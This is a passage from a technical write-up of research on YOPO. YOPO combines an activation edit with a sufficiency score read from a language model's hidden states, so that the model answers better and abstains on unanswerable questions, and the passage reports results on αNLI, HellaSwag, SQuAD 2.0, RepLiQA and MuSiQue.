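YOPO, the combined system, keeps the writer's edit for the answer and undoes it for the score. It does this with a small network that Luo and colleagues call the map:

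1. Run each training prompt twice, once without the writer and once with it, and save the hidden state at the layer where the direction is read. Call the two states h_off and h_on.
2. Train the map M to turn the edited state back into the unedited one, by minimising the average of ‖M(h_on) − h_off‖².
3. On a new prompt, run the model once, with the writer on.
4. Compute the score s = d · M(h_on), where d is the same direction as before.
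5. Abstain if s is below the threshold. Otherwise give the answer from the same run.

The map has the form

M(h) = h + U σ(Vh)

The matrix V compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers (hence "rank 64"), σ is a smooth nonlinear function applied to each, and U expands the result back to full size. In the 7B model, the hidden state has 3,584 numbers, so U and V together have 2 × 64 × 3,584, or about 459,000, trainable parameters. U starts at zero, so the map initially changes nothing and learns only a correction.

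For the MLP writer at 1.5B, the map recovers

(0.888 − 0.836) / (0.919 − 0.836) = 0.052 / 0.083 = 63 per cent

of the lost AUROC on HellaSwag. At 3B it recovers slightly more than half. It can't restore information that the edit has destroyed, so the recovered part must still have been in the edited state, in a form that the fixed direction ranked badly.

Training the map requires no labels, although the writer and the direction need them. Keeping labels out of the map seems to help it transfer. The researchers also trained small classifiers to judge sufficiency directly from the edited states at 1.5B. Their AUROC was 0.972 to 0.979 on αNLI, well above the 0.944 with the map, but 0.846 to 0.867 on HellaSwag, below the 0.888 with the map.

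The map's target is the unedited state, even where the edited state gives a better score. On αNLI at 7B, it therefore lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.986. On HellaSwag, the 3B model with LoRA had almost nothing to repair, and the map made the ranking worse.

### The four-version test

Luo and colleagues measure answering and abstaining together using 100 αNLI items in each of the four versions described earlier. The model should abstain in the version with unrelated text and choose the better explanation in the other three. Three-way accuracy is the share of all 400 items on which the model responds correctly.

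A model that always picks the same explanation is right on about half of the answerable items and none of the others:

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375

The frozen 1.5B model gets exactly this score. A model that answered every answerable question correctly but never abstained would score 0.75, and one that abstained whenever it should and guessed on the rest would score 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625.

| | αNLI 1.5B | 3B | 7B | HellaSwag 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
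|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.604 |
| Writer alone | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.592 |
| Direction alone | 0.560 | 0.743 | 0.828 | 0.602 | 0.560 | 0.780 |
| Both, one pass, no map | 0.698 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| YOPO | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.858 | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.768 |
| Two passes | 0.753 | 0.790 | 0.863 | 0.598 | 0.642 | 0.768 |

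On αNLI, YOPO beats the writer alone and the direction alone at every size, and it stays within 0.01 of the two-pass system. The researchers say it halves the compute. This holds for αNLI, where a single pass gives the answer, but a system that writes long replies would save less, because the pass YOPO removes only reads the prompt.

The map contributes less than this table suggests. Over four training runs at 1.5B, the average was 0.717 without the map and 0.754 with it, a gain of 3.7 points instead of 5.5. At 7B, the averages over three runs were 0.871 without the map and 0.868 with it. The researchers initially started the map from random values, but changed this after seeing results because the map had failed to learn on two other models. The change also lowered the αNLI score at 7B by 2.2 points.

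On HellaSwag, YOPO scores about the same as the direction alone at 1.5B and slightly lower at 7B. The writer learned from αNLI and doesn't improve HellaSwag answers at those sizes, so combining it with the direction doesn't help. At 3B, the writer does improve answers, and YOPO scores 6.6 points higher than the direction alone.

The frozen model is also a weak comparison, because its prompt offers only the two explanations and no option to abstain. With a "cannot answer" option and an adjusted threshold, the frozen 7B model scored 0.815 on αNLI and 0.784 on HellaSwag. YOPO scores higher than this prompted model on αNLI but lower on HellaSwag.

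Luo and colleagues ran the αNLI test on ten models from six families, with up to 7 billion parameters and one training run each. YOPO scored within 0.02 of the two-pass system on nine of them. But on three of the ten, including Mistral-7B, the writer did not improve accuracy. Mistral's improvement from 0.375 to 0.530 came entirely from abstaining.

### Human-labelled questions and perfect abstention

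The tests on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and the two versions of MuSiQue are closer to ordinary use, because the model answers in its own words and people labelled which questions have an answer. The system abstains if the score is low or the model writes "unanswerable". For these tests, the researchers used labelled examples from each dataset to choose the reading layer and the threshold.

With three model sizes, three kinds of writer (the MLP writer, LoFiT and LoReFT) and four datasets, there are 36 settings. YOPO beat the frozen model's own replies in 31 of them and came within 0.03 of the two-pass system in 34. All five losses to the frozen model were on MuSiQue-Full. These are the results for the 7B model with the MLP writer:

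| | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | MuSiQue-Curated | MuSiQue-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.826 | 0.622 | 0.625 | 0.508 |
| Writer alone | 0.530 | 0.468 | 0.393 | 0.227 |
| Direction alone | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.621 | 0.508 |
| YOPO | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.721 | 0.504 |
| Two passes | 0.832 | 0.850 | 0.696 | 0.509 |
| Perfect abstention, frozen model's answers | 0.945 | 0.816 | 0.660 | 0.536 |
| Perfect abstention, writer's answers | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.726 |

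Some of the 31 wins are narrow, such as the 0.9-point gain on SQuAD 2.0. The large gains have different sources. On RepLiQA, most of the improvement comes from the direction alone, because the frozen model answers too many questions it should decline. On MuSiQue-Curated, the direction alone adds nothing, and the model improves only when the writer also makes it attempt the answerable questions.

The last two rows show what a system would score if it abstained on exactly the unanswerable questions. It would get all of those right, along with the share a of the answerable ones, for a total of

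(1 + a) / 2

For the frozen model on MuSiQue-Full, this is (1 + 0.072)/2 = 0.536, less than 3 points above its actual score. Luo and colleagues conclude that answering, not abstention, limits performance on the two MuSiQue sets. This is true of the frozen model, which either declines the answerable questions or mostly gets them wrong.

This is no longer true once the writer is on. Given the writer's accuracy, perfect abstention would score 0.726 on MuSiQue-Full (last row), 22 points above YOPO. The writer gets many more answers right, but the direction ranks these passages too poorly to tell which questions the system should decline. YOPO can also exceed the frozen model's bound on RepLiQA and MuSiQue-Curated because it gives different answers from the frozen model.

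### One edit trained for both tasks

Luo and colleagues trained a writer to choose among two answers and "cannot answer", using a single edit for both answering and abstaining. At 7B, the version trained on αNLI scored 0.880 on that task, higher than YOPO or the two-pass system. A single edit can evidently improve both answers and abstentions on the task the writer was trained for.

On HellaSwag the same writer scored only 0.726. Several changes to its training protected the answers, but each made the abstention score worse. For example, with a penalty on drift in the model's answer probabilities, accuracy on answerable HellaSwag items reached 0.811, but the AUROC of the abstention score fell from 0.934 to 0.897. At 1.5B, the αNLI-trained version abstained on just 8 per cent of the insufficient HellaSwag items. These failures are a practical reason to keep the score separate from the edit.

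### Interference and a common cause

These experiments show that the two repairs interfere with each other, but not that the two failures share a cause. The frozen model has no writer, so a writer's side effects can't explain why it left evidence unused or answered without any. An edit strong enough to change the answers might also disturb an unrelated score read from the same vector. Comparing the writer's edits with random edits of the same length would show whether the sufficiency score is especially sensitive to the writer.

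Combining the two repairs gives almost the sum of their separate gains. On αNLI at 1.5B, the writer alone adds 0.215 and the direction alone adds 0.185, a total of 0.400, while YOPO, which uses both, adds 0.378. The test makes such a result more likely because it counts correct answers and justified abstentions on different items, so the gains don't necessarily point to two independent faults.

The MuSiQue results are harder to explain by one simple cause. The frozen 7B model declined more than half of the answerable questions in the curated set, including many that it could answer once the writer was on. A general tendency to answer would explain why models respond to questions that lack information, but not why this model declined so many answerable ones.

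Comparisons between models don't reveal a shared fault either. If one weakness caused both failures, models that answer more accurately should usually abstain better too. Kirichenko and colleagues found this pattern on maths problems with missing information, but on questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models were worse at abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better on unanswerable questions. This is only indirect evidence, since a model can also gain accuracy by knowing more facts.

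The commit-abstain circuit is the most detailed proposed mechanism, but it covers only one of the failures. In the KEY1 example, "apple" and "banana" both count as starting an answer, so the margin Nguyen and colleagues use can't distinguish the right word from the wrong one.
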